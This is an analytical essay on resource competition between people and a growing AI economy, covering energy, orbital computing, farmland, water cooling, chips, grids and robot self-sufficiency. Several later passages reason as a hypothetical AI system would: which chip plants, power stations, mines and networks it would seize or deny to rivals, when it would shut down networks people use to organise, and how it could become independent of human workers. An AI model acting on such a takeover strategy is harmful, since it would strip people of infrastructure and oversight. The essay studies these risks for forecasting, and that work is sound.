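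Cooling in space is only partly free, despite what promoters often say. With no air or water to carry heat away, satellites have to radiate it from large surfaces. A radiator at 60°C gives off about 700 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt station would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, in addition to about 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels.

All of this has to get into orbit. Suppose a complete satellite weighed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it used, which is probably optimistic. Satellites using one gigawatt would then weigh 10,000 tonnes, and launching them would take 100 flights of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. Moving all the data centres the IEA expects in 2030 would take 11,400 flights, more than 30 a day for a year. Engineers also can't easily repair a satellite or replace its chips when better ones come out.

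Computing in orbit is the most practical version of the argument that AI systems would leave Earth to us. If launches became cheap enough, even a system that cared nothing for people might put its computers there, out of our way. But rockets, solar panels and chips are made in factories on Earth, which run on electricity generated here, so moving to orbit would increase demand for those factories and their electricity in the early years.

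### How soon the demand would reach people

The table below shows how many times the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025 would have to double to reach the scales above.

| Scale | Power | Doublings from today's data centres | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of today's energy use | 20 TW | 8.5 | 42 |
| Waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 TW | 14.4 | 71 |
| Boiling the oceans in a decade | 11.5 million TW | 27.6 | 137 |
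| All the Sun's light | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | 52.6 | 261 |

Most of the disagreement about timing is about how long a doubling takes. At 15% growth it takes five years, and governments would have decades to respond. If it took one year, the climate would be in danger in about 14 years. The AI sites that the IEA tracks have doubled their capacity about every seven months, but they did it by buying chips, turbines and grid connections from a much larger economy, which can't grow at that pace. TechRadar reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and that new transmission lines take several times longer.

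These delays come partly from permits and partly from a shortage of skilled workers and specialised factories. AI systems that could run factories and construction sites with little human help might remove much of the second cause. A sharp fall in the time it takes to build a power plant or a chip factory would therefore be the clearest warning, more informative than data centres' total electricity use. Falling launch costs would be a reassuring sign, since they make it easier to expand without using land.

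*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that some AI systems might not want a fast expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. But if several systems held power, some of them could start one unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought them.

Before any of this, people are likely to feel AI's demand for energy through fuel. The IEA expects data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired generators by 2030, mostly in the United States. These would compete with fertiliser factories for gas, but could hardly cause a fertiliser shortage on their own. Even if all 27 gigawatts ran day and night, they would burn only about 1% of the gas the world now uses. If this capacity grew by 15% a year, it would burn about 5% of today's gas supply by the early 2040s, and wheat farmers would notice the effect on fertiliser well before any change in sunlight.

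## Farmland and fresh water

An AI economy would have to grow enormously before its solar panels crowded out the world's crops, but it could compete with farmers for particular fields and wells much sooner. How much it competed would depend on what it needed the land and water for.

### What a machine would want in a field

People value farmland for soil that holds water and nutrients, rain in the right months, and a season long enough to ripen a crop. A data centre or solar plant needs firm, level, well-drained ground near a power line, and gravel would serve as well as fertile soil. An AI system would therefore value a field for its terrain and location rather than its fertility.

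Land prices already follow this pattern. BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers* also describes a Kentucky family who refused more than $43,000 an acre for half their farm, in an area where land was worth about $6,000. In northern Virginia, according to Jacobs, an investor paid $615 million for fewer than 100 acres zoned for data centres, more than ten times the price four years earlier, although the soil had not improved. Developers used to look for sites near large cities with good fibre-optic links, but Rabb and Banister (2026) report that developers now look first for available power and a community willing to accept them.

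A builder that ignores fertility may still choose fertile land, though, because farmers cleared, levelled and drained the good soils long ago, and roads and power lines followed. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov traced the outlines of 42 of the largest American data centres by hand and compared them with land-cover maps from 2018. Cropland, including pasture and hay, made up about 60% of their combined 51 square kilometres, but it covers less than a quarter of the contiguous United States.

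### One hectare under corn and under panels

A hectare of good American farmland might grow about $1,900 of corn. This figure is based on official projections for 2026/27 of 183 bushels an acre at $4.20 a bushel, listed by farmdoc, a farm-economics service at the University of Illinois. The same projections give about $1,350 for soybeans and $630 for wheat.

Solar panels that average 10 watts per square metre would produce 100 kilowatts on that hectare, or 876 megawatt-hours a year. At $60 a megawatt-hour, that electricity would sell for about $52,600, 28 times the value of the corn, but most of the money pays for the panels. PV Tech's *US utility PV up 56% in 2024* reports Berkeley Lab's finding that electricity from new American solar plants cost an average of $60 a megawatt-hour without tax credits, which would leave nothing for the land. Costs elsewhere are lower. pv magazine USA's *Global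 utility-scale solar levelized cost of electricity to decline 2% in 2025* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF put the global figure for plants with fixed panels at $35 in 2025 and expects $25 by 2035.

By Marshall's rule, the most a solar developer can offer for the use of the hectare is the revenue from the electricity minus the cost of building and running the plant.

| Price of electricity per MWh | Sales per hectare | Left for the land if solar costs $60 | Left for the land if solar costs $35 |
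|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $35,000 | a loss of $17,500 | $4,400 |
| $60 | $52,600 | nothing | $21,900 |
| $80 | $70,100 | $17,500 | $39,400 |

A corn crop is worth only $2.20 for each megawatt-hour of electricity that solar panels would produce on the same land. If electricity sells for even $2.50 per megawatt-hour more than it costs to make, panels leave more money for the landowner than the corn brings in before the farmer pays for seed, fertiliser or diesel. Those costs are high enough that official figures imply corn growers will lose $213 an acre in 2026, according to the American Soybean Association's *USDA ups soybean acres amid growing global supplies*. A small change in the price of electricity therefore determines whether a hectare is worth nothing to a solar developer or several times what a farmer could pay.

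The comparison is different when measured in energy. The corn crop, about 11.5 tonnes, contains enough food energy to supply 5.6 kilowatts all year. Eaten directly, it would feed about 56 people. The panels produce 18 times as much energy, but as electricity, which can't feed people. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, put the power use of a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, the hectare's panels could run about 65 of these chips.

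### When land would become the limit

For now, equipment costs far more than the land under it. A solar plant needs roughly four watts of peak capacity for each watt of average output, so panels for the hectare would cost about $640,000 at the $1.61 per watt that PV Tech reports. If chips cost $30,000 each, the 65 chips would cost nearly $2 million. The land would cost $20,000, or less than 1% of the total, at the $8,000 an acre that Ohio farmland fetched before data-centre bids. Farmland would have to sell for more than 30 times that price to match the cost of the panels.

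Factories are also far from making enough solar panels to cover the available land. The world outside China added 124 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to Prospect's *The case against data centres is growing* (2026). Those panels would cover about 3,100 square kilometres. Even at four times that pace, to allow for China, covering the 2 million square kilometres needed to match today's world energy use would take about 160 years.

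Land would replace equipment as the main limit if factories could make solar panels much faster, perhaps because machines ran the factories. Panels covering an area the size of the Sahara would yield about 90 terawatts at 10 watts per square metre, between four and five times what the world uses now. Data centre demand would reach 90 terawatts in about 53 years at its current growth of 15% a year, or in about 11 years if it doubled every year. Well before then, builders would have used up the accessible empty land and would be bidding for farmland.

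Crowded countries would reach the limit sooner. Syed and colleagues note that Bangladesh has 1,100 people per square kilometre. If each of them used energy at the world's average rate of 2.5 kilowatts, all from solar plants inside the country, panels would cover more than a quarter of Bangladesh. This would affect farmers there even if no AI systems were involved.

### How much farmland has gone so far

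Nobody keeps a complete register of the land used by American data centres, so Breakthrough Journal estimated it from 79 operating sites that report both area and power capacity. Its estimate is 27,000 to 47,000 acres nationwide, and the higher number includes land that companies hold for later expansion. The total could reach 64,000 to 215,000 acres by 2035.

American farms covered 873.95 million acres in 2025, 2.51 million fewer than a year earlier, according to USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026). That one-year loss is more than 50 times the area that all the country's data centres occupy, including those not built on farmland. Most of the loss has other causes, chiefly housing. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that three large projects in Texas are expected to take at least 16,000 acres, but the state lost 1.8 million acres of farmland to other uses between 2017 and 2022,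 or about 16,000 acres every 16 days.

Reports differ on how often data centres replace farms, mainly because they count different things. Truthout's figure of one in five covers all operating centres. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* cites a Washington Post finding that about 40% of hyperscale sites, the largest kind, stand on land that was already developed and the rest on former farmland, shrubland and forest. Janosov's 60% is a share of area, which gives more weight to the biggest campuses, and these tend to be on fields. Farmland's share is probably rising. In Truthout's data, more than a third of the centres planned or under construction displace farms. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 67% of planned centres will be in rural areas, whereas 87% of existing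 ones are in cities.

Generating a data centre's power can take much more land than its buildings do. Breakthrough Journal gives a median of 0.58 acres of data centre per megawatt. At that density, a hectare of data centre running at full capacity uses as much electricity as 43 hectares of solar panels produce. Powering all 47 gigawatts of American data centres from solar plants alone would take about 1.2 million acres, or 0.13% of the country's farmland. Gas supplies a good deal of their power, though, and it needs little space. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) describes a former coal plant in Pennsylvania where developers plan up to 4.5 gigawatts of gas generation on 3,200 acres, about 35 times as much power per acre as solar.

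Official figures on solar plants don't show how much of their electricity goes to data centres. *Utility-Scale Solar and Wind Development in Rural Areas* (Maguire, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) found that 70% of rural solar farms built between 2009 and 2020 were on agricultural land, and that about 15% of the land around them shifted out of farming. Solar and wind together occupied an estimated 424,000 rural acres in 2020, according to FERN's *Land near solar and wind farms tends to remain in agriculture*.

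### Two local disputes

These national shares mean little to a family whose farm is on the route. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, Talen Energy asked officials to rezone about 1,300 acres of farmland for a data centre next to its gas-fired power station. Newsmax's *Trump's Push for More AI Data Centers Faces Backlash* (2025) describes a planning meeting that drew more than 300 protesters. Talen said the project would take 350 acres that support soybeans, corn and livestock, and residents feared for a nearby soybean processing plant. Losing that land seems unlikely to harm the plant, since 350 acres grow fewer than 20,000 bushels of soybeans a year and a large processor handles tens of millions. Residents' worries about electricity bills and water are better founded.

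In Prince William County, Virginia, developers want to build at least 37 data centres on some 2,000 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. Homeowners sued, and in August 2025 a judge revoked the rezoning, as The American Prospect's *Beating Back Data Centers* (2025) reports. Compass, one of the developers, planned to appeal, and the fight was still going on in May 2026, according to Mother Jones' *A Hallowed Monument to US History May Be Assailed by Data Centers* (2026). Opponents at an earlier hearing included a man whose family had farmed the land for generations. But the judge ruled against the project because the county had failed to give proper public notice, so the ruling doesn't show how much protection farmland would have had if the county had given it.

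Power lines can cause the same conflict in places without data centres. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virginia data centers are running out of power* describes a proposed 70-mile line that would cross a family's 150-year-old fruit farm in Maryland.

Data centres may also affect nearby farms through prices. American farms' electricity costs are set to rise from $5.75 billion in 2019 to $8.5 billion in 2026, according to the Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, though data centres are only one cause. The bureau also says a tax rule lets farmers who sell to a developer defer the tax by buying other land, which can raise farmland prices in places the developer never considered. By contrast, Janosov found no sign that vegetation suffered outside the sites. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, on what CoStar describes as former cotton, corn and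 soybean fields, the loss of greenery faded within about 250 metres of the edge.

### How cooling uses water

A chip turns all the electricity it uses into heat. Many data centres carry this heat away in water and then let some of the water evaporate in a cooling tower. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 million joules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so each kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres. Towers need more than this because operators have to flush out the salts that build up as water evaporates. Syed and colleagues give 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour in hot climates.

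Power stations evaporate water too, and this can matter more than the water used for cooling at the data centre. The table shows total litres per kilowatt-hour, from estimates that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid adapted from earlier work.

| Cooling at the data centre | Solar power | Gas power | Coal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | 0.07 | 1.20 | 2.23 |
| Liquid-cooled chips, dry cooler with a little spray | 0.17 | 1.31 | 2.34 |
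| Water-cooled chiller with cooling tower | 1.94 | 3.07 | 4.10 |

A data centre that uses almost no water on site but runs on coal power consumes more water in total than one with cooling towers that runs on solar power.

Data centres use little water compared with farms. They drew 485 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, and at 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour they would have consumed about 0.9 cubic kilometres of water. Farms withdraw about 2,800 cubic kilometres a year, some 3,000 times as much.

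Syed and colleagues report that data centres in India consumed roughly 150 billion litres of water in 2024, and they expect this to double by 2030. That is 0.15 cubic kilometres, compared with the 650 to 700 that Indian farms withdraw each year. The estimate is also probably too high. At the paper's figure of 25.5 million litres a year for a one-megawatt centre, it would take 5.9 gigawatts of data centres to use that much water, and India had only one or two. Including water evaporated at power stations would not fully explain the gap. Syed and colleagues add that 25.5 million litres would meet the daily needs of 300,000 people, but that is for a single day, and the same water would supply only about 800 people for a year.

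### Why the strain is local

Water is heavy and cheap, so people seldom move it far, and plenty in one river basin does little to relieve a shortage in another. A large data centre uses about 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 50,000, according to a rough figure in Prospect. That is 6.9 billion litres a year, enough to irrigate nearly 1,400 hectares of corn with half a metre of water. A centre that used this much water in cooling towers would draw about 400 megawatts and might occupy only 100 hectares. Per hectare, it would use about 14 times as much water as the irrigated corn.

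Demand for cooling also peaks in hot weather, when crops and gardens need water most. Much of the water used is drinking water, which Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report made up 78% of the water Google counted in its 2024 disclosure. Janosov cites a study that found about a fifth of American servers' direct water use comes from basins already under moderate or high water stress.

In such a basin, a data centre can usually outbid a farm. Suppose that cooling without water raises a site's electricity use by 10%, and electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Avoiding evaporation then costs 0.6 cents for every 1.9 litres saved, or about $3 per cubic metre. An operator who cared only about cost would keep evaporating water until it cost more than that. Corn that needs half a metre of irrigation brings in only 40 cents per cubic metre of water, before subtracting any other expense. On price alone,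 water would therefore move from fields to cooling towers wherever farmers could sell it, unless the operator had something cheaper to use.

### Getting rid of heat without fresh water

Dry cooling is one of several existing alternatives to evaporative cooling. Fans blow outside air over radiators full of warm liquid. The radiators can't cool the liquid below the temperature of the air, so on hot days the site either runs chillers, which use more electricity, or sprays some water. Many liquid-cooled AI servers can use coolant at 40°C or warmer, so dry cooling is easier for them than it was for older machines.

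Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes between the chips and a heat exchanger. The loop only moves heat, so a site that sends the heat to a cooling tower still evaporates water, although companies often present closed loops as a way to save it. The figures in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid imply that liquid-cooled chips use about 1.75 litres of water per kilowatt-hour when their heat goes to a cooling tower, and 0.14 when it goes to a dry cooler. In Syed and colleagues' model of a site in the United Arab Emirates, immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of fluid that doesn't conduct electricity, cut water use by 98.3%.

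A data centre on the coast can be cooled without consuming fresh water by pumping cold seawater through a heat exchanger and returning the warmed water to the sea. A one-gigawatt centre that warmed the water by 10°C would need about 25 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. Seawater cooling is awkward to run because salt corrodes the equipment, shellfish grow in the pipes, and the warm outflow can harm marine life close to shore.

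The operator could also make fresh water from the sea with little extra energy. Modern desalination plants that force seawater through membranes use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so even a data centre that evaporated 3 litres for every kilowatt-hour would add only about 1% to its electricity use. The older heat-driven plants common in the Gulf would add several times that. Syed and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in the Gulf, where more computing needs more cooling water and therefore more energy for desalination, but at these rates the loop is weak.

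An AI system free to build anywhere would have little lasting use for fresh water. It could release its heat on a cold coast, in a deep lake or on a windy plain in a cool climate. Many such places are poor farmland, so cooling would give it a reason to build away from food production. Its other needs might lead it to build closer to farms and towns, since cold places get weak sunlight for much of the year, and today's power lines, chip suppliers and repair crews are mostly where people live. A new system short of time would probably use the cheapest cooling near existing power, which could well be a town's water supply.

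### Food without the industry behind it

AI systems could cause hunger without touching any field or river. If they ran the world's factories, refineries and freight for their own purposes and took no interest in farming, farms would lose their supplies one after another.

Diesel would run short first, because farms store only a limited amount. Planting and harvest each last a few weeks, and a crop that misses either is largely lost for the year. Farmers would lack nitrogen fertiliser at the next sowing, and those who grow hybrid corn would also need new seed, since seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. Spare parts would run out more gradually. Cities would depend on whatever trucks, trains and cold stores still ran. The world's grain stocks would last roughly a hundred days, and about half of that grain is in China.

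In theory, the remaining harvest might come close to feeding everyone. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If all of it yielded as much wheat as the plot at Rothamsted that has had no fertiliser since 1843, and people kept a sixth of the grain for seed, each person would have about 1,900 kilocalories a day, slightly under the 2,065 a person needs. But this assumes that all cropland is as good as Rothamsted's, that nobody feeds grain to animals, that nothing spoils, and that food still reaches the cities. Without fuel or freight, the last assumption would fail first. Farming households in regions that use few purchased inputs would have the best chance of having enough to eat, and people in large cities the worst.

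People could adapt much better to a gradual loss of fertiliser and fuel than to a sudden one. In 2026, when fertiliser was scarce and expensive but still on sale, American farmers could plant soybeans, which take nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots. Over several years, people could also spread more manure, grow oil crops for tractor fuel and eat the grain that now feeds livestock, but they could do very little of this in one season.

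The outcome also depends on whether the systems ignored the suppliers as well as the farms. Machines that ran on electricity would have little use for a diesel refinery or a fertiliser plant. If the systems abandoned these facilities, people could try to restart them, but a fertiliser plant would stay idle if the systems also took its gas. Making ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser, accounts for only about 1% of the world's energy use. In an energy shortage it would therefore be easy to overlook, but protecting it would take little energy from other uses.

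### Signs of real competition for food land

Public opposition to data centres is a poor measure of the danger to food, because people object for many reasons besides food. In a February 2026 survey by White and colleagues, Americans rated their worry about losing farmland to data centres at 4.56 on a scale of 1 to 7, below their worry about water (4.77) and electricity costs (5.17). Opposition can stop projects, and according to CBS News it disrupted at least 45 in the second quarter of 2026.

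Rents on ordinary farmland far from power lines would be better evidence of demand for land. So far the very high offers have been for sites with power, which suggests that developers are short of grid connections rather than land. If rents rose across whole farming regions, with no rise in crop prices to explain it, the demand would be for land itself.

Builders would also start to use land more sparingly, for example by closing the gaps between rows of solar panels. Data centre developers may already be doing this. Breakthrough Journal notes that Meta raised the planned capacity of Hyperion from about 2 to 5 gigawatts while the site grew only from 2,250 to about 3,650 acres, though denser chips could explain that as easily as scarce land.

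Official statistics could show much of how far data centres and their power plants are displacing farms if they recorded what replaced each lost farm and where new power plants send their electricity. Data centres and the plants built for them would have to take hundreds of thousands of acres a year to become a major cause of farmland loss in the United States. The effect on food would appear later, as lower harvests or higher prices in years without a drought, war or fertiliser shortage.

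Planning software would show neglect of farmland before construction began. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where to build the world's AI data centres and, under its conservative assumptions, excludes cropland as a site for power sources other than wind and solar. The researchers had to add that rule because a calculation based on power and land prices doesn't otherwise include the value of food. If companies or AI agents chose sites with models that left the rule out, farmland would lose that protection.

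## Chips, power grids and factories

An AI system could cool its chips with seawater and put its solar panels in a desert, but for some years it would still need the chip plants, power stations and mines that people already run. The wants of people and AI systems overlap most on this infrastructure because nearly everything else depends on it.

### Which assets to hold, build or deny to others

An AI system could take control of an existing asset or build a new one, and it might also gain by stopping others from using the existing one. The choice depends largely on how long building takes. In an economy that doubled every year, a two-year delay would leave a builder at a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached. A system in a hurry would therefore value existing assets most where new ones are slow to build.

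Chip plants are among the hardest assets to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, using parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI system would want to hold the existing plants and keep them running. It would also have reason to stop others from using them, because a rival AI would need their chips and a plant is much easier to disable than to rebuild.

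Data centres are easier to replace, since developers can build one in a year or two once they have power and chips. An AI system would hold enough of them to keep running and would build more, but no single one would be essential.

Power stations and lines would be worth holding for longer. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that the electricity supply would take about four years to double even after AI could do all human work. Some developers already build generators beside their computers, and an AI system would have reason to do the same so that no grid operator could cut it off.

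A system spread over many sites would need telephone and internet networks to connect them. It might control the networks through software without owning the cables, and people could then go on using them. But if people used the networks to organise against the system, it would have reason to shut them down.

An AI system would want ports open to its own cargo as long as it needed chips, ores and machine parts shipped across oceans. It would lose interest in them if it could make everything on one continent. People who import their food could go hungry even with a fully working port, if its cranes were busy with machine parts.

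Mining is only about 1% of economic output, according to Binder, so a system could pay far more for ore without slowing down much. However, opening a new mine usually takes more than a decade, and a few materials, such as the high-purity quartz that chipmakers need, come from very few places. A system would want to control those mines, and could badly hurt a rival by closing them.

Robots are the main thing an AI system would have to build, because few capable ones exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Factories also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, but most of these do a fixed job in one place.

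### Why the machines still need crews

If an AI system seized a power grid today, the grid would soon fail without the people who run it. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates that many coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours if nobody watched the controls. National Geographic, in a similar exercise, estimates that fossil-fuel plants would run for at most 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel. Nuclear plants can run for about 500 days between refuellings and correct small faults automatically, but they usually shut down when the grid around them fails.

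These figures are rough, since both articles imagined a zombie outbreak and The Straight Dope relied partly on the opinions of plant operators. Even if the real times were ten times longer, an AI system that lost the crews would have less than two weeks to replace them. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, until parts began to fail.

Chip plants depend on knowledge that is hard to write down. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI-testing organisation METR, replies that companies will train AI systems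 in this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough system could relearn the rest by experiment. Her first argument is strong for chip plants, where the potential profits are large, but weaker for the many obscure suppliers further up the chain, where she relies on general-purpose robots.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Some are hard to replace because of where they work. Lee points out that if a plant needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there cannot.

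This dependence gives even an indifferent system reason to keep the power on and the workers alive. But those workers number in the tens of millions, about 1% of humanity or less. They need food, homes, doctors and schools for their children, so a system would have reason to look after a larger group, though still not everyone.

Being needed also does not make people free. Lee describes a society where an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. He hopes people would refuse, but thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything themselves. In a post from early 2026, Cotra also accepts that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for some physical tasks.

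### What self-sufficiency would require

In the same post, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the population would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Later it would have to replace materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from its industry.

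Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a condition for humanoid robots to increase their own numbers. Let *r* be the number of robots that each robot helps to build in a year while there are still few of them, and let *δ* be the fraction of robots that wear out each year. Let *a* be the number of robots in billions, and let *K* measure how much more each robot produces as the total grows. The robots multiply without factories run by people only if

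(*r*/*δ*) × exp(*Ka*) > 1.

Suppose that each year a fifth of robots wear out and each robot helps build 0.1 new ones. With few robots the left side is 0.5, so their number would shrink if people stopped making them. If *K* is 2, the left side passes 1 at about 350 million robots, so people would have to build that many first. These numbers are only illustrative. Zaccone and colleagues offer no forecast because no data on robots building robots exist yet, and the date when robots would outnumber people in their model varies widely with the assumptions.

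Besides robots, self-sufficiency also requires every essential process to keep running. If a machine economy depends on 100 separate processes and each has a 99% chance of running for a year without people, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 processes, it is about 1 in 23,000. Spare capacity and stocks of parts would improve these odds a lot, but the calculation shows why Lee considers the last 1% of tasks so important.

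Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. They differ mainly over robots. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited mostly by their AI, which further progress would fix. Lee thinks they also need better hands and more durability, and he has seen simpler machines spread slowly. Delivery robots seemed to work well when he reported on them, but they were still far from common six years later.

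### How fast factories could multiply

Binder's growth estimate rests on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. With only one industry, the calculation is short. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines makes *y* dollars' worth of goods a year, a fraction *m* of those goods goes on materials and energy, and a fraction *d* of the machines wears out. The growth rate is then

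*g* = *y*(1 − *m*) − *d*.

If *y* is 1.6, *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, growth is 0.7 a year and the stock of machines doubles in about a year. Today's economy can't grow this fast because it would have no workers to run the extra machines, so people sensibly consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit. A robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

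Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year, using American production methods from 2017. In Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the time rises to just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects and factories run at today's hours. In Part 3, production methods adapt to robots, and the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, concludes that robots might double in number within months even if only the earnings of existing robots paid for new ones.

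| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, American methods of 2017 | All physical output | About 1 year |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | All physical output | Closer to 2 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | All physical output | 4 to 8 months |
| Binder, starting from today's economy | Electricity supply | About 4 years, then 2 |
| Denain and Rivière, with human workers | Humanoid robots made per year, to 2030 | 8 to 9 months |

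The last row comes from a scenario in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think yearly production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision gears are the scarcest part, and today's supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

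A robot working day and night works as many hours as about four people, so 3 million robots could work as many hours as 13 million workers. If production stayed at that level, a few years' output would match Cotra's tens of millions. The number of robots might therefore stop being the main obstacle in the early 2030s, leaving the problems Lee raises about hands, repairs and know-how. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week would work far fewer hours than this estimate assumes.

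Much of the criticism of Binder's estimate concerns chips. A commenter on Part 1 thought doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to slow an economy already built for growth, but said he hadn't studied the question in detail. His reply barely covers the early years, when an AI system would depend most on existing chip plants.

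Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to the tasks that remained. This is a good reply about growth, but it also means a machine economy could be enormous and still need people.

Someone else asked who would buy all this output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others replied that states in an arms race could use any amount. The most important criticism is probably from a reader who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. The reader thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did little to establish how likely it was.

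If growth were this fast, people's infrastructure would not stay valuable to machines for long. After five doublings, what exists today would be about 3% of the total. Moorhouse's interview covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. A power station that lasts 50 years is a poor investment for an owner who will need a thousand times as much power within ten years. A system might hold people's power stations at first and later ignore them, or clear them away if they stood on useful ground.

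Growth might also happen without factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. The LessWrong page for *The Industrial Explosion* includes a suggestion that biological robots, grown from organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies, could build ordinary mines and factories. With machines like these, an AI system would become independent of the grid much sooner, but Lee thinks they could take decades to develop.

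### Why power is contested more than comfort

A power station affects how much its owner can build, defend and seize later, so a rival can gain by wrecking it, even without using it. The same is not true of a swimming pool, which only gives its owner comfort.

Suppose two rivals have 100 power stations each, and one of them can destroy 50 of the other's but would lose 10 of its own in the attack. Attacking would leave it worse off if it wanted only electricity, but would help if it wanted to be stronger than its rival, because its share of the remaining stations would rise from 50% to 64%.

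States already reason this way. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two states that each try to build up their own chips, electricity, water and skilled staff while damaging the other's. It cites Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. In the model, a state with plenty of chips stalls when it runs short of electricity or water. This suggests that an attacker would do the most damage by attacking its rival's scarcest resource, which could easily be electricity from a grid that also serves homes and hospitals.

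Binder notes that if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the capacity to make weapons. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligence to be able to stop all other AI programmes by force. An AI system with long-term goals would have the same reason to shut down rivals' plants. Households with no part in the contest might then lose their electricity.

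### Firms and households on the Texas grid

Firms that run AI systems compete with households for grid power, though no AI system is seizing power stations today. Texas has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. Casper (2026) reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that by August 2026 large users had asked the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, while the state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requested power. Their share alone is nearly four times the average power that the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030, so developers can't intend to build most of what they have requested power for.

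Large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first joint study of grid connection requests, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt campus, that is $50 million, or about 0.25% of the roughly $20 billion cost of its chips.

Households can end up paying for projects that never open. If a utility spent $1 billion on power lines for a campus that never opened, and recovered the money from a million households at $100 million a year, each household would pay $100 more a year. If the campus opened and paid its share, their bills could fall, because it would also help pay for the existing grid.

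Electricity prices can rise even when every developer pays for its own power lines, because everyone buys from the same power stations. On the grid that PJM runs across 13 eastern and midwestern states, the price paid to power stations for promising to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. The market's independent monitor attributed the rise mainly to data centres. For a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the busiest hour, the increase is about $175 a year, though utilities pass it on in different ways.

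AI firms can bear higher electricity prices far more easily than households can. A one-gigawatt campus uses about $500 million of electricity a year at $60 a megawatt-hour, while its chips cost about $4 billion a year if they last five years. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about 12% to the combined cost.

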